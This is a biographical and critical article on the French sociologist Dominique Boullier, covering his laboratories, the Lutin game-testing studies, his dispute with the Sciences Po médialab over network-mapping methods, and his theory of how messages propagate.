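# Dominique Boullier: career and work of a French sociologist of digital technology

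## Training, Rennes, Compiègne and the Lutin user lab, to 2009

Dominique Boullier (born 1954) is a French sociologist and linguist who has studied digital technology, and what people do with it, since the 1980s. He is professor emeritus at Sciences Po, the Paris university for the social sciences. Much of his career went into founding or running laboratories. The record of that work is largely his own account: interviews, and a CV that Boullier put online and that stops in 2015. The main posts are these:

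- 1982–1989: researcher at the University of Rennes 2, with a stay at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1985–86
- 1989–1996: head of the consulting company Euristic Media
- 1996–2005: professor at the University of Technology of Compiègne, and director of its Costech laboratory from 1998
- 2004–2008: director of the Lutin user lab in Paris
- 2005–2009: professor of sociology at Rennes 2
- 2009–2015: professor at Sciences Po, where he ran the médialab with Bruno Latour until 2013
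- from 2015: École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL)
- by May 2019: back at Sciences Po, where he now holds the emeritus title

### Sociology, linguistics and actor-network theory

In *Le grand entretien avec Dominique Boullier*, a long interview from May 2019, Gilbert, Vignon and Khatchatourov asked what stood out in this path, and Boullier chose the word "eclecticism". Boullier's degrees fit that description. The doctorate (1987) is in sociology, from the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS) in Paris, but an anthropologist, Gérard Althabe, supervised it. Its subject was housing and generations. In a recent essay, *Médias sociaux, machines à chaos*, Boullier describes it as a thesis on adolescence, the age when a person can no longer live in the parents' world and has yet to make another. *Dominique Boullier*, a short biography from the French urban think tank La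 Fabrique de la Cité, gives Bordeaux as the source of the doctorate. EHESS is probably right, because the CV lists it along with the year.

Boullier learned structural linguistics from Jean Gagnepain. It treats a language as a system of differences, in which each sound or word is defined only by its contrast with the others. He took a master's degree in the subject in 1991, four years after his doctorate. In 1995 he obtained a habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, in information and communication sciences. He says that anthropology taught him to step outside his own world and that the combinations and formal rigour of linguistics prepared him for computing, though he adds that he never did any serious coding.

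Boullier encountered actor-network theory at Berkeley, where he was a visiting scholar in the sociologist Manuel Castells's laboratory and got to know the research that Michel Callon and Bruno Latour were doing in France. Their theory explains social life by tracing links among people, objects and messages, and it treats all of them as able to act. Acting here means making a difference to what others do, with or without intention. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers whether or not a policeman stands beside it, so a sociologist who leaves it out will miss part of the reason the street is quiet. The theory's term for objects, messages and living things that make others act is "non-humans". Researchers who use this approach follow the links one at a time to see what they hold together, rather than starting with "society" as a ready-made force.

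The idea is easiest to see with knowledge. In *Le numérique, technologie cognitive*, Boullier (2017) follows Callon, Latour and their colleague Madeleine Akrich in holding that no knowledge exists without a material support, whether people are working it out, storing it, discussing it or passing it on. He also draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of an airliner's cockpit. Information passes constantly between pilots, manuals, external indicators and automatic systems, which together keep track of the speeds for landing. Because the knowledge is spread across all of them, it could not be found by studying only the pilots' minds.

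In the theory, anything that acts is an "actant", a term taken from Algirdas Julien Greimas, a semiotician (a student of how signs make meaning) who analysed stories. For Greimas an actant is a role in a plot, such as the helper or the opponent, defined by what it does to the other roles. A horse or a ring can fill it as well as a person can. Boullier therefore sees no complete break between Gagnepain's linguistics and Callon and Latour's sociology, since both work with elements that get their identity from their relations and that an analyst can combine. He made the move because of technology. He told Gilbert and colleagues that Callon and Latour took it seriously early on, when few people in France did.

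Boullier nevertheless criticizes the theory for sometimes giving way to a simple accumulation of observations, with no comparison between them. He also says it was a war machine against institutions from the very start. That makes it a slightly odd fit for him, because institution was the subject of his own work in the 1980s.

### "Connecter n'est pas instituer"

The research post at Rennes covered urban anthropology and the social uses of communication technology. Boullier studied telephone messaging services in 1985, and in 1987 published an article comparing citizens' band radio with life on a large housing estate. Looking back, he sees both as small-scale examples of his later diagnosis that groups in contact generate polarisation and stress on their own if nothing moderates them.

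Boullier widened the comparison in a 1988 report, *"Connecter n'est pas instituer". Nouvelles technologies de communication et autres dispositifs pousse-au-jouir* (roughly, "To connect is not to institute: new communication technologies and other devices that push people to enjoy"). Three decades later, he told Gilbert and colleagues that he had done fieldwork on messaging services, leisure parks and the holiday-village company Club Med, and compared the mechanisms at work in each. The comparison seems useful because a holiday village needs no telephone line. If it affects people in the same way as a messaging service does, the telephone connection can't be the whole explanation.

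He thought all three places shared a push to enjoy, a phrase he borrowed from Gérard Miller. Each constantly stimulates people and calls on them to react. In 2019, now taking social networks into account, he argued that people who must react at once have no time to form a desire, let alone a project, and that they imitate each other. Law loses its hold, and whoever is first, biggest, fastest or most shocking takes everything. Although everyone is in contact, no one has a place that the others are bound to recognise. His 2019 recollection doesn't show how much of this reasoning he had worked out in 1988 and how much he added after Facebook.

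Boullier uses "institution" here in a sense tied to places, and explicitly not to authorities. An institution guarantees each person a place, and the guarantee requires a guarantor, a third party outside the dealings between any two people. The vocabulary comes from Pierre Legendre, a psychoanalyst and historian of law whom Boullier met while working as a carer at a psychiatric centre in Nantes. Boullier practised institutional psychoanalysis there, a form of therapy that works on the group life of a hospital and on relations between carers and patients.

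His example in *Médias sociaux, machines à chaos* is the kitchen at La Borde, the clinic where the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari worked. Cooking together can draw psychotic patients into exchanges with others, but it can also harden into a routine that each person repeats mechanically. Boullier says the outcome depends on whether the kitchen stays connected to the rest of the hospital. When it starts to become isolated, carers rearrange the room or change the rota. He saw something similar on police patrols he joined while researching crowds. Some officers, he says, carried the institution with them and could calm drunk and excited people by their presence alone, while frightened colleagues could not.

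Boullier doesn't claim that connecting people never gives them places, and three similar cases couldn't prove it. He considers Wikipedia, which exists only because people connect to it, a real institution because it has procedures for arbitration, keeps a history of every page, and protects disagreement in its discussion spaces. The slogan is therefore best read narrowly, to mean that links alone do not produce recognised places and that somebody has to build the rules that do. Vignon also pressed him about taking a much cooler view of institutions in his book on urban events, *La ville-événement* (2010). Boullier replied that institutions, because of their protocols, fail to grasp what is just emerging, and that they rely on professionals on the ground to sense it for them.

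### A company, Compiègne, and Rennes again

In 1989 Boullier founded Euristic Media, a consulting company for technical communication, such as manuals, and interface usability. He sold it when he became a professor. The experience left him irritated by start-up culture, which he thinks exploits and caricatures founders' enthusiasm. It also left him with a professional interest in how firms learn about their users. In *La connaissance stratégique des usages*, written when he was a professor at Compiègne, he observes that all developers take for granted that they must know their users. Firms get that knowledge officially through marketing departments, which act as the users' authorised spokesmen, and informally through their own experience. He argues that how firms learn about users affects what they learn; a user lab is another way of learning about them.

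From 1998 to 2005, Boullier directed Costech, a laboratory in Compiègne where 40 researchers worked on knowledge, organisation and technical systems. He succeeded the philosopher Bernard Stiegler and John Stewart. He likes to call himself an *instituteur*, French for a primary-school teacher, in the literal sense of someone who institutes, because he set up working groups across disciplines and gave each member a recognised place in them. He says this meant fighting to stop colleagues from disqualifying one another, and that it is one reason he published less than he should have. Costech researchers were studying cognitive saturation, the effect of cutting activity into ever shorter and choppier phases, and Boullier credits them with much of what he later wrote about attention.

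He also designed and headed Dicit, a master's course in technical writing and the design of industrial documentation, which ran online from 1997 to 2005 on IBM's Lotus Notes software. His CV calls it the first online master's curriculum in France, a claim supported only by his own account. He drew on the course for articles in 2000 and 2001, and the title of one states that technical choices are teaching choices. He also advised the head of the department for information and communication sciences at the CNRS, the national research organisation, starting in 2001 according to the CV and in 2000 according to the interview. After that experience, he criticised the CNRS for protecting disciplines when he thought the interesting questions fell between them.

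Boullier also founded the review *Cosmopolitiques*, which he described to Stream as a laboratory for the practices of political ecology. "Cosmopolitics", a theme he shares with Latour and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, concerns how modern life cut people off from nature, animals and other things they had been attached to. He told Gilbert and colleagues that the review aimed to bring different positions together without ruling any of them out in advance.

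Boullier returned to Rennes 2 in 2005 as professor of sociology and directed a laboratory there from 2006 to 2009. His CV lists it as the Laboratoire d'anthropologie et de sociologie (LAS), with 110 scholars, but in the 2019 interview he calls it LARES. *Lutin Game Lab* (Boullier, Lohard and colleagues, 2009) gives LAS as the research team's affiliation, which supports the CV. In 2007–08 he also led the project for Loustic, a user lab in Rennes that opened in 2009. By then he had already built one in Paris.

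### The Lutin user lab

Lutin (Laboratoire des usages en technologies d'information numérique) was a user lab, a place for observing and measuring how people use digital devices and software. It was housed in the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, a science museum in Paris, where it could recruit visitors as testers. Boullier says he opened it in 2004, and according to his CV he directed it until 2008. According to La Fabrique de la Cité, he created it in 2002 and headed it until 2007. The earlier starting date may refer to planning before the lab opened, but this is a guess. Boullier told Gilbert and colleagues that Lutin was devoted entirely to measuring behaviour, though with the aim of giving users back a place.

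The Lutin Game Lab, a project funded by the French research agency ANR, studied whether a studio can find out before release if players will like its game. Audrey Lohard, Antoine Visonneau and Boullier tried to answer this question with what they called an artificial expert, a program from the company Intellitech that looks for rules linking a game's features to players' opinions of it.

The researchers picked 24 games, six in each of four genres: action-adventure, first-person shooters, casual games and real-time strategy. In each genre, the specialist press had rated three games well and three less well. The team collected three kinds of data. Players filled in an 11-question form with seven-point scales, such as boring to captivating or difficult to easy. The researchers answered 106 factual questions about each game, such as whether it had a score or a time limit. Designers, students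 from games schools and a few independents rated finer qualities, using forms that professionals had drafted in workshops at Lutin. Each expert had to rate all six games in a genre, comparing each with other games of its kind and setting aside personal taste.

In each session, a tester played one game for 50 minutes, took 10 minutes to fill in the form, then did the same with a second game. Ten people rated each game, for a total of 240 tests. The breakdown that Boullier and colleagues published adds up to 120 testers, 94 of them men and 90 aged between 15 and 25. The researchers had trouble finding women, especially for the shooters and strategy games.

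The program used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this game is rather difficult" can be true to a degree, from 0 to 1, instead of simply true or false. A mark of 4.5 out of 7 can therefore belong partly to "rather easy" and partly to the neutral middle, which lets a computer calculate with vague judgements. Each model consisted of two to four if-then rules using at most eight variables. The program produced about 15,000 models for each question on the players' form. The team kept those that stayed accurate when it removed data points and recalculated, as a check against models that fitted only the data used to build them.

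Around 70 models survived for shooters, and around 35 each for casual and strategy games. One explained why players found a shooter boring or captivating by five variables:

- time limits on some objectives
- access to the avatar's profile
- the match between weapons and their sounds
- how the weapons played
- vehicles

A shooter with no vehicles was classed as "rather boring", but the rule for "very captivating" specified vehicles only in certain sequences, so adding more and more would not have helped. In strategy games, players' enjoyment rose with the number of cultural references they had to learn, from very few (1.25 out of 7) to several (5.22). The team took this to mean that seasoned players want a game to draw on their expertise.

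The predictions are weaker. To demonstrate the model, the researchers simulated a shooter with a secondary view (an alternative aiming view) on every weapon. The predicted score was 3.57 out of 7, towards "rather difficult". With the view on only a few weapons, it rose to 4.94, nearly "rather easy". But Boullier and colleagues undercut this example later, when they list the difficulty of shooters among the judgements for which they found no sufficiently robust model. For shooters, the program could also choose among 164 expert and factual variables but had only six games to learn from, so some rules will fit by luck. Only tests on new games could show which ones, and in 2008 the studios were too busy for the team to try the models on a game in development. The researchers left out the action-adventure genre because too few experts returned their forms. They expected the models to last about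 three years before players' tastes changed.

A humbler method from the same project did reach a real game. For Quick Reality Check, the same three researchers reduced a test to about an hour:

1. five minutes to get used to the game
2. ten minutes of exercises
3. about 25 minutes of free play, with a few interruptions for questions
4. the exercises again, to see whether the player had improved
5. a five-minute questionnaire
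6. a five-minute open interview

Early versions needed three experimenters and a lot of video. An hour of recording took about three hours to analyse, so ten testers meant 30 hours of work, which was too slow for the games industry. The final version needed one experimenter and used sensors inside the game to log what players did. The studio Kylotonn tried it on a prototype called *Crusaders* with five testers. Each learned the controls in a 19-step tutorial and fought three enemies in an arena before and after free play. The researchers and the designer then reviewed each problem using the logs, the notes and maps of each player's route, and the studio changed its prototype.

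Another group at Lutin, under the psychologist Charles Tijus, recorded eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate and breathing while people played, and compared the gaze of novices with that of experts. The group could relate these measures to the type of game, the player's skill and the situation on screen, and thought them more objective than questionnaires. But it found no one-to-one correspondence between the measurements and what players reported of their own experience. This was an awkward finding for a laboratory that measured behaviour to learn about users, and the group left the problem for further work.

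## The Sciences Po médialab with Bruno Latour, and the dispute over its methods

Boullier was special adviser on digital strategy to Richard Descoings, the director of Sciences Po, from 2008 to 2012. In 2009 he also became a professor there and, with Latour, scientific coordinator of the médialab, the university's new digital research laboratory. He has elsewhere given 2013 as the year he stopped coordinating the lab, but *Médialab stories*, his 2018 critique of it, gives 2015.

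The lab was probably founded in 2009, although the date is sometimes given as 2008. The 2009 date comes from *An unexpected journey* (Venturini, Jacomy and colleagues, 2017), a history of the lab that Latour co-wrote. Boullier told Gilbert and colleagues that he created the lab with Latour. *Mapping complexity at the Médialab Sciences Po in Paris* (Chardronnet, 2016) credits the initiative to Latour and names the engineer Paul Girard and the sociologist of science Tommaso Venturini as the lab's first staff. It doesn't mention Boullier, perhaps because Chardronnet visited in March 2016, after Boullier had left.

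From 2012 to 2015 Boullier was also executive director of Forccast, an eight-year teaching programme with 13 partners and a budget of €6 million. It was built around controversy mapping, a method that Callon and Latour had designed at the École des Mines long before the médialab existed. Students take an ongoing dispute about science or technology, such as net neutrality or the ethics of DNA tests, and trace the people, objects and arguments involved in it.

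### How the lab made a map

Girard told Chardronnet that the médialab was meant to give social scientists shared equipment, much like an instrumentation service in the hard sciences. By 2016 about thirty people worked there, many of them engineers. In the early years their main technique was web topology, which maps websites by the links between them, so that closely linked sites form clusters.

One of these maps later became Boullier's main exhibit against the method. It came from Solen, a research project on e-books. The team suspected that e-books would catch on only if readers could lend, resell and give them away as they do printed books, and it wanted to see who was talking about books online. Boullier, Crépel and Jacomy (2016), in *Zoomer n'est pas explorer* ("Zooming is not exploring"), describe how they built the map:

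1. Fieldwork gave them a starting list of 783 websites about books.
2. In December 2010 the company Linkfluence ran a crawler, a program that follows links from site to site. It collected every site one step away that shared at least two links with the list. The result was 7,187 sites and 120,217 links.
3. The researchers removed search engines, social networks, foreign domain names, inactive sites and the sites with the fewest connections. That left 3,289 sites and 52,884 links.
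4. A program called Gephi arranged the sites on a screen. Its layout algorithm makes all the dots push one another apart and treats each link as a spring pulling two dots together, so sites with many links between them end up close.
5. A clustering algorithm picked out groups of sites with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It found nine main ones, after the team had merged some tiny clusters into larger ones by hand.
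6. The researchers visited every site and tagged it by type and literary genre, without looking at the clusters. They then named each cluster after its commonest tags.

Readers' blogs appeared on the left of the map, and publishers, libraries and the media on the right. The three recall that within minutes they were telling a story in which French publishers wanted to compete with the American platforms in e-books while ignoring the people who discussed books online. The map convinced their audiences too. It also encouraged a quick switch from the word "cluster", which describes the output of a calculation, to "community", which makes a claim about people.

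The lab used Gephi in almost every project. Boullier says this was because Mathieu Jacomy, one of Gephi's lead developers, joined the lab early on. Jacomy was part of the lab's wider connection to Compiègne, where Franck Ghitalla, the French pioneer of web topology, had trained many of the lab's members, including Boullier.

### Tarde's monads

The lab also had a theory to go with the maps. *The whole is always smaller than its parts* (Latour, Jensen et al., 2012) revived an idea of Gabriel Tarde (1843–1904), a French sociologist who tried to do without the notions of individual and society. Boullier co-wrote it with Latour, Venturini and two researchers from Lyon, Pablo Jensen and Sebastian Grauwin.

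Social scientists usually assume two levels, with individuals below and structures above, and argue about how to get from one to the other. Latour and colleagues thought the two levels were a by-product of poor access to data. Their example is someone who looks up an economist, "Hervé C.", before a meeting. At first the searcher has only a name. Each click adds an attribute (a chair at the Paris School of Management, a doctorate from Penn, work on how stakeholders vote) until the list fits only one person. Clicking on the school then brings up another list, which includes Hervé C. The searcher has gone from a person to an institution without changing level. Knowing that the school attracted him also slightly changes the searcher's picture of it.

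Tarde took the word "monad" from the philosopher Leibniz for an entity of this kind, which is a point of view on all the others rather than a part of a larger whole. In the paper's title, the whole is smaller in the sense of being simpler. A professor has many attributes besides belonging to the school, but all the school's professors share far fewer.

Latour and colleagues contrasted this with models that reduce people to a few traits. Three states (excitable, active and passive) are enough to reproduce a wave going round a stadium, but little of life is that simple. They argued that the idea of a structure above individuals has lost support where researchers have managed to follow those individuals closely. Early primatologists saw baboon troops as rigid hierarchies run by males, until better tracking of each animal revealed how socially skilled the females were.

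*The Whole is Always Smaller Than Its Parts* acknowledges that the approach fails where nobody can tell the entities apart, as with atoms in a gas, or where the records must stay private. It also sets aside the question of how attributes get from real life into a database. This is a large omission, because the quality of a profile depends on how its data were recorded. The paper nonetheless won the *British Journal of Sociology*'s annual award for 2014.

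### The lab's case for continuity

Venturini and colleagues built their history of the lab around the same idea. They say they started out believing in big data and expected its novelty to lie in its volume. They came to value the diversity of digital traces instead, which changed who they worked with, how they worked and what they thought about theory. It led them towards what they call "a more continuous sociology", in which researchers no longer have to choose between qualitative and quantitative work, or between single situations and large aggregates.

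According to a passage that Boullier quotes, the older division of labour let researchers study the global picture or a single interaction, but not observe how the global picture was built from interactions. The Law Factory, a médialab platform that tracks amendments to bills in the French parliament, is probably the best example of the new approach's advantages. Had the team analysed a few bills by hand, it would not have known whether its findings held for the others. With the platform, it could follow any single amendment and compare it with all the rest.

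Venturini and colleagues acknowledged that researchers have to detach digital traces from their original setting and refit them for research, and that this takes a lot of work and skill.

### Boullier's reply

Boullier argues that this continuity was an illusion that led the lab away from actor-network theory, the approach it was supposed to put into practice. His criticism covers the mixing of qualitative and quantitative data, the rule of following the actors, the zoom, and the word "network".

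Boullier argues that computers can only calculate with separate units. Somebody must first cut experience into categories, which introduces a break however fine the categories are. He cites the lab's work on climate negotiations, which relied on the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a published record of the talks. The lab conceded that the bulletin omits most of the detail of what happened in the room, and that this omission made it easy for a computer to process. Cleaning the text then took most of the project's time. Boullier sees the opposite problem in controversy mapping, where researchers relied almost entirely on fieldwork and where thorough counting took more effort than it was worth. The early médialab had no trained statistician.

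Boullier is right about calculation, but Venturini and colleagues were also making a claim about access, on which he had earlier agreed with them. In 2016 he and his colleagues called it a considerable advantage that a researcher can go from a cluster back to the live website behind each dot, and compared this to being able to revisit the people in an opinion poll and check their answers.

Boullier objects that "following the actors", a rule for fieldwork, turned into a wish to collect everything. He says that apparently unlimited digital traces raised hopes of a complete copy of social life, and Venturini and Latour did compare digital media to a giant roll of carbon paper. Boullier calls the result "digital positivism" and finds it surprising in researchers trained to study how instruments shape results. He presents the slogan as still current and dates the quotation to 2017. But the only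 work by Venturini and Latour in his list of references is from 2010, so he may have been attacking a position that was already some years old.

His examples are more persuasive than the slogan. The lab was disappointed with Twitter because tweets about the climate talks showed each country's general agenda but not how the bargaining moved. Boullier replies that Twitter is good for seeing which terms catch on, but poor for finding a negotiated agreement. He thinks the lab had the right tool in the Law Factory but used it to ask an old question. It emphasised correlations between amendments and the characteristics of the politicians who wrote them, when it could have followed thousands of bills as they changed and seen which lawmakers each bill brought together.

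### Zooming in on comics and children's books

The lab liked to compare its maps to a zoom lens that let a researcher start with the whole web of books and move in smoothly on a single blog. Boullier had tried to do this himself, so it is the best-documented part of his case. In 2018 he recalled a graph of 5,500 sites, but the 2016 figures are 7,187 sites for the crawl and 3,289 for the final map. The 2016 figures are more likely to be right because they come with a full account of the filtering.

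Boullier and colleagues had noticed an oddity. The clustering algorithm separated comics and manga from children's literature, yet on the map the two clusters lay tangled together, and nobody on the team could say why. They first tried a literal zoom. They cut the two clusters out of the map and left every dot where it was. The picture was cleaner but explained nothing, because the position of each dot still depended on thousands of sites that were no longer visible. So they recalculated the map again and again, changing one thing at a time:

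- **The layout.** Five of the six layout algorithms supplied with Gephi kept the clusters tangled. One, Yifan Hu, pulled them further apart, though many comics sites stayed on the children's side.
- **The clustering threshold.** The default setting of 1 gave nine clusters. A setting of 0.5 gave up to 22, and a setting of 2 gave three. With three, comics and children's books fell into the same cluster and the tangle disappeared.
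- **The neighbours.** When the team removed the largest cluster, the book trade and media, the two began to separate. When it removed the three largest, they came apart completely.
- **The labels.** The team then coloured the sites by type of author instead of genre. A new division appeared, between the blogs of readers and the blogs where illustrators and writers publish their own work.

Changing the labels prompted the researchers to go back to the illustrators' blogs, where they found that most of the illustrators produced both comics and children's books. Their blogs linked heavily to one another, which kept the two clusters together.

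Boullier concludes that zooming is an artefact, since every closer look was a new calculation with new settings. This is hard to dispute as a description of what the team did. The threshold test alone is a good reason to distrust a count of "nine communities" read directly from a map, because another setting would have produced three or 22.

But Boullier goes further in 2018, when he writes that recalculating produces "totally different results". His own example doesn't bear that out. Most of the layouts agreed about the tangle. The algorithms are close relatives, so their agreement proves less than six independent tests would, but the tangle also turned out to have a cause outside the software, in people who do two kinds of work. He also says that the fieldwork on reading and the map of websites were completely disconnected. Yet the fieldwork supplied the 783 starting sites, and it took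 a person reading blogs to solve the puzzle. (The fieldwork also led to a book, by Le Bechec, Boullier and Crépel (2018), *Le livre-échange*.)

It is also a single case, and the team picked it because it looked strange. In 2016 the three researchers drew the fairly modest lesson that social scientists who use graphs need agreed procedures and robustness tests before they publish a picture. Jacomy signed that article and, a year later, the lab's history, which praises continuity. He presumably saw no contradiction, and there may not be one, because a researcher can need a fresh calculation for every view and still learn something by moving between views.

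### Which kind of network?

Boullier's last objection is theoretical, so better maps wouldn't resolve it. In actor-network theory, he says, a network emerges as people and things become connected, and it looks different depending on where the researcher enters. A web map instead shows it as a finished set of positions seen from above. A hyperlink records that whoever runs one site chose to point to another, but not what passed between them or what the link meant.

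He gives the example of a study of Sciences Po's teaching staff, for which the lab reused data that the sociologist Luc Boltanski had collected. The data followed Pierre Bourdieu's theory, in which people hold positions in a social field, and covered only individuals and the institutions they came from. A graph of such data can only show positions. It could not show how ideas had spread among these people and perhaps built the institution, because the data did not record ideas. Ghitalla was a structuralist looking for hidden structures, so the technique suited him. Boullier thinks Latour's lab adopted it because it was available. By 2009 Facebook and Twitter were already producing new measures of what circulates, and he says the lab's programme left them out.

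Boullier writes that he shared these assumptions with his colleagues until he came up against their flaws, and that the lab's choices were "also my responsibility". He also calls the choice of Gephi "perfectly justified", given the technology available. This candour makes him a credible witness to how the lab worked, but it doesn't settle whether another method would have done better. Following a title or an opinion from blog to blog might have taught the Solen team more about books, but nobody could check this because the crawl had collected only links.

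Boullier accepts that mapping structures is legitimate social science, with a century of work behind it. He objects only to doing it in the name of actor-network theory, which rejects structures as an explanation. A researcher who doesn't use that theory could therefore accept his whole argument and keep using Gephi.

Venturini and Jacomy had in fact conceded much of this a year before Boullier's article came out. Venturini, Munk and Jacomy (2019), in *Actor-Network VS Network Analysis VS Digital Networks*, ask whether the three kinds of network are the same and answer that they are not. The chapter was online by December 2017, so it isn't a reply to him. They give four reasons:

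- Digital traces are partial, and the media that record them also change what people do. Here they drop the carbon-paper image and compare digital media to the paper that replaced parchment.
- An actor-network mixes people, laboratories, substances and theories, while the standard mathematics of graphs treats all nodes as equivalent and copes badly with links of different kinds, especially hostile ones.
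- In actor-network theory an actor and its network are the same thing seen in two ways. Graph analysts measure nodes and networks separately.
- Graphs are poor at change. Analysts usually study what moves through a network that stays put, whereas for actor-network theorists the movement makes the network, as children leave trails when they run through long grass.

The point about change is very close to Boullier's own, but the three disagree with him about what to do next. They say a graph can be useful without resembling an actor-network, just as a map can be useful without looking like the land. It only has to preserve differences that matter, and the kind of layout Gephi uses preserves one, because sites sit closer together the more they are connected, directly or through others. The tangled clusters support this argument, since a map of links, despite its faults, led the team to a group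 of illustrators it hadn't thought to look for. The clusters are a weaker answer to Boullier's theoretical objection, because a picture of who is close to whom still leaves out whatever brought them together.

In April 2018, Venturini and several colleagues proposed eight practical precautions for digital methods, to help researchers distinguish the effects of a medium from the behaviour it records. Boullier replied that the list lacked the requirement he cared about most, that concepts, questions, data and tools should all fit the same theory.

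By then he was directing the Social Media Lab at EPFL in Lausanne and working on his own version of actor-network theory. In 2019 he told Gilbert and colleagues that he wanted it to be "computational" and to also include comparing and counting cases.

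## Lausanne and the theory of propagation

Boullier went to Lausanne in 2015 to direct EPFL's Social Media Lab and was also a senior researcher at its Digital Humanities Institute. He told Gilbert and colleagues that he had left the médialab because of the incoherence he saw there. His colleagues there were busy producing graphs and could not take up his proposals. In the foreword to *Propagations*, his book on how things spread, Boullier (2023) adds that he wanted data scientists to test his ideas at a time when machine learning was transforming their field.

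Boullier had these ideas before he moved to Lausanne. He first presented them in public at a computing conference in Paris in 2013 and started a seminar on "third-generation social sciences" the following year. He and Latour had discussed several names for what spreads, including "vibrations" and "replications". Boullier's papers from the Lausanne years mostly use "replications", and the book uses "propagations".

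At EPFL he talked regularly with Franco Moretti, a literary scholar who uses computers to study thousands of novels at once. Boullier credits Moretti with showing him how to take digital tools seriously without being dazzled by them. Both think a researcher cannot leave the choice of texts to software. Boullier also taught engineering students, which he says helped him understand what he could reasonably expect from data science.

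By May 2019 he was back at Sciences Po, in its centre for European studies and comparative politics. He taught a course on propagation there every semester until 2022, and says the book owes a lot to his students' case studies.

The lab produced mainly theory and method. Boullier published papers on replications in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but when he left he had yet to run the large empirical test he hoped for. He wanted European Research Council funding to study what affects whether memes and tweets succeed. In his slides for a July 2025 conference at Cerisy (Boullier 2025, in *Propagations*), he still describes the framework as "to be validated".

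### Machine learning and the size of a problem

Boullier's contact with data scientists led directly to an article on complexity, which he wrote with El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a computer scientist he had met at EPFL. Complexity here means how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a researcher describes posts by yes-or-no features, such as whether a post has a picture or names a person. Ten features give 1,024 possible combinations (2^10), and thirty give more than a billion. Most of those combinations will contain no posts, so the computer has nothing to compare.

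In *How Machine Learning is challenged by algorithmic complexity classes*, Boullier and El Mhamdi (2020) start from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's classification of machine learning into schools, one of which classifies a new case by its resemblance to known ones. They then examine what competitors on Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, reported doing. The competitors' decisions depended mainly on the available data and the complexity of the problem. Boullier and El Mhamdi take this as a reason to doubt that machine learning is all-powerful.

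Kaggle is convenient to study because a contest normally supplies the data and the measure of success, while an engineer elsewhere may have to choose both. But the article identifies two jobs for social scientists. They can explore the dimensions of a problem before anyone calculates, and help decide which ones to drop.

Boullier thinks data scientists need that help because they often take their categories from common sense. When a calculation is too heavy, they cut variables without always checking whether the remaining ones make conceptual sense. He criticizes Latour, by contrast, for cutting nothing. Boullier accepts collecting every entity as the creative stage of research, but wants a second stage that reduces them.

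### Census, poll and trace

Boullier's history of social science starts from what researchers could count. By the end of the nineteenth century, states could count whole populations, and the US census of 1890 used Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines. Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, was then making "society" into something with power over individuals. In *Suicide* (1897), he compared official suicide rates and found that they stayed fairly steady from year to year but differed between groups, such as Protestants and Catholics. Since nobody decides to keep a national rate steady, he looked for the cause of that steadiness in the structure of society.

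Sample polls made "opinion" measurable. In 1936 the American pollster George Gallup correctly predicted Franklin Roosevelt's re-election from a sample. The magazine *Literary Digest* got the result wrong despite receiving more than two million replies, partly because the people on its mailing lists weren't typical voters. A good poll needs a sample that resembles the population, even if it covers only a small part of it. Pollsters locate the power to act in individual preferences, which they add up and call opinion.

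Online platforms now record when people post, copy and click. Boullier argues that these traces make a third object measurable, the circulating message. Tarde tried to explain social life by imitation in the 1890s and imagined a "glorymeter" to measure reputation, but he had no way to collect the data.

These are the main entries in Boullier's scheme:

| | Society | Opinion | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
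| Data | Census | Sample poll | Digital traces |
| Standard for good data | Exhaustiveness | Representativeness | Traceability |
| Main clients | States | Mass media | Brands |
| Who collects | National institutes | Polling institutes | Web platforms |
| What has the power to act | Social structures | Individual preferences | Whatever circulates |
| Where beliefs come from | Inheritance | Personal choice | Neighbours |
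| Role of people | Heirs | Decision-makers | Carriers |

Boullier doesn't mean by the bottom row that people are only carriers. He told Gilbert and colleagues that researchers choose arbitrarily, for the sake of an inquiry, whether to attribute the power to act to structures, individuals or messages. A sociologist can therefore study structures without believing that they control everything people do.

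The word "generation" is a little misleading, since the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a single water pump in 1854, long before Gallup's polls, and *Propagations* uses the case. Boullier seems aware of the problem. He worries that a historical sequence will look like a plan to replace the older methods, so he prefers to speak of three points of view, which he says are equally legitimate. He thought Latour was wasting time attacking Pierre Bourdieu's sociology of structures in *Le Monde*, since Bourdieu's followers had built a model that shaped how everyone sees social life.

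Boullier keeps the views apart because each attributes the power to act to something different and so needs its own data and calculations. In *Médialab stories*, he calls them "impossible to combine", except for someone nostalgic for the map in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which is as large as the country it shows.

In 2023 he is less definite. One chapter of the book is titled "The impossible synthesis", but the introduction calls a synthesis premature because the theory of propagation is so new. That weaker claim is easier to defend. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral's 2018 study of news on Twitter, which Boullier cites, found that people were more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, even after allowing for the sender's followers and activity. The study combines a property of the message with properties of the sender in one calculation. It isn't a full theory of all three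 views, but it suggests that they can share more than Boullier allowed in 2018.

### #MeToo from three sides

In October 2017, after press reports of sexual assault by the film producer Harvey Weinstein, the actor Alyssa Milano asked women on Twitter who had experienced sexual harassment or assault to reply "me too". The hashtag that followed is useful for comparing the three views because each would lead a researcher to collect different data.

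A researcher studying structures would count cases of harassment by occupation, rank and sex, and perhaps map which groups of accounts used the hashtag. This could show who is most exposed and why so many people had kept quiet. It would not explain why the hashtag spread when it did, since bosses already had the same power over their employees in September.

A pollster would ask a representative sample whether they had experienced harassment, whether they would report it, and what they thought of the campaign. The sample would include people who never posted, so a poll is the best way to estimate how many agreed. But a poll taken months later records opinions that have had time to settle, and it would easily miss that a woman posted because three of her friends had done so in the past hour. On Twitter, a researcher who starts from individuals would look for influencers such as Milano.

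To study how a hashtag about harassment propagates, a researcher would collect the posts with their times, follow the copies and replies, and note how the wording changed from one language to another. The resulting curve and history would show when the hashtag took off and which versions people picked up. They would leave out everyone who stayed silent or had no account, and they couldn't show whether any harasser lost a job. Mocking posts would also be counted as successful propagation until someone read them.

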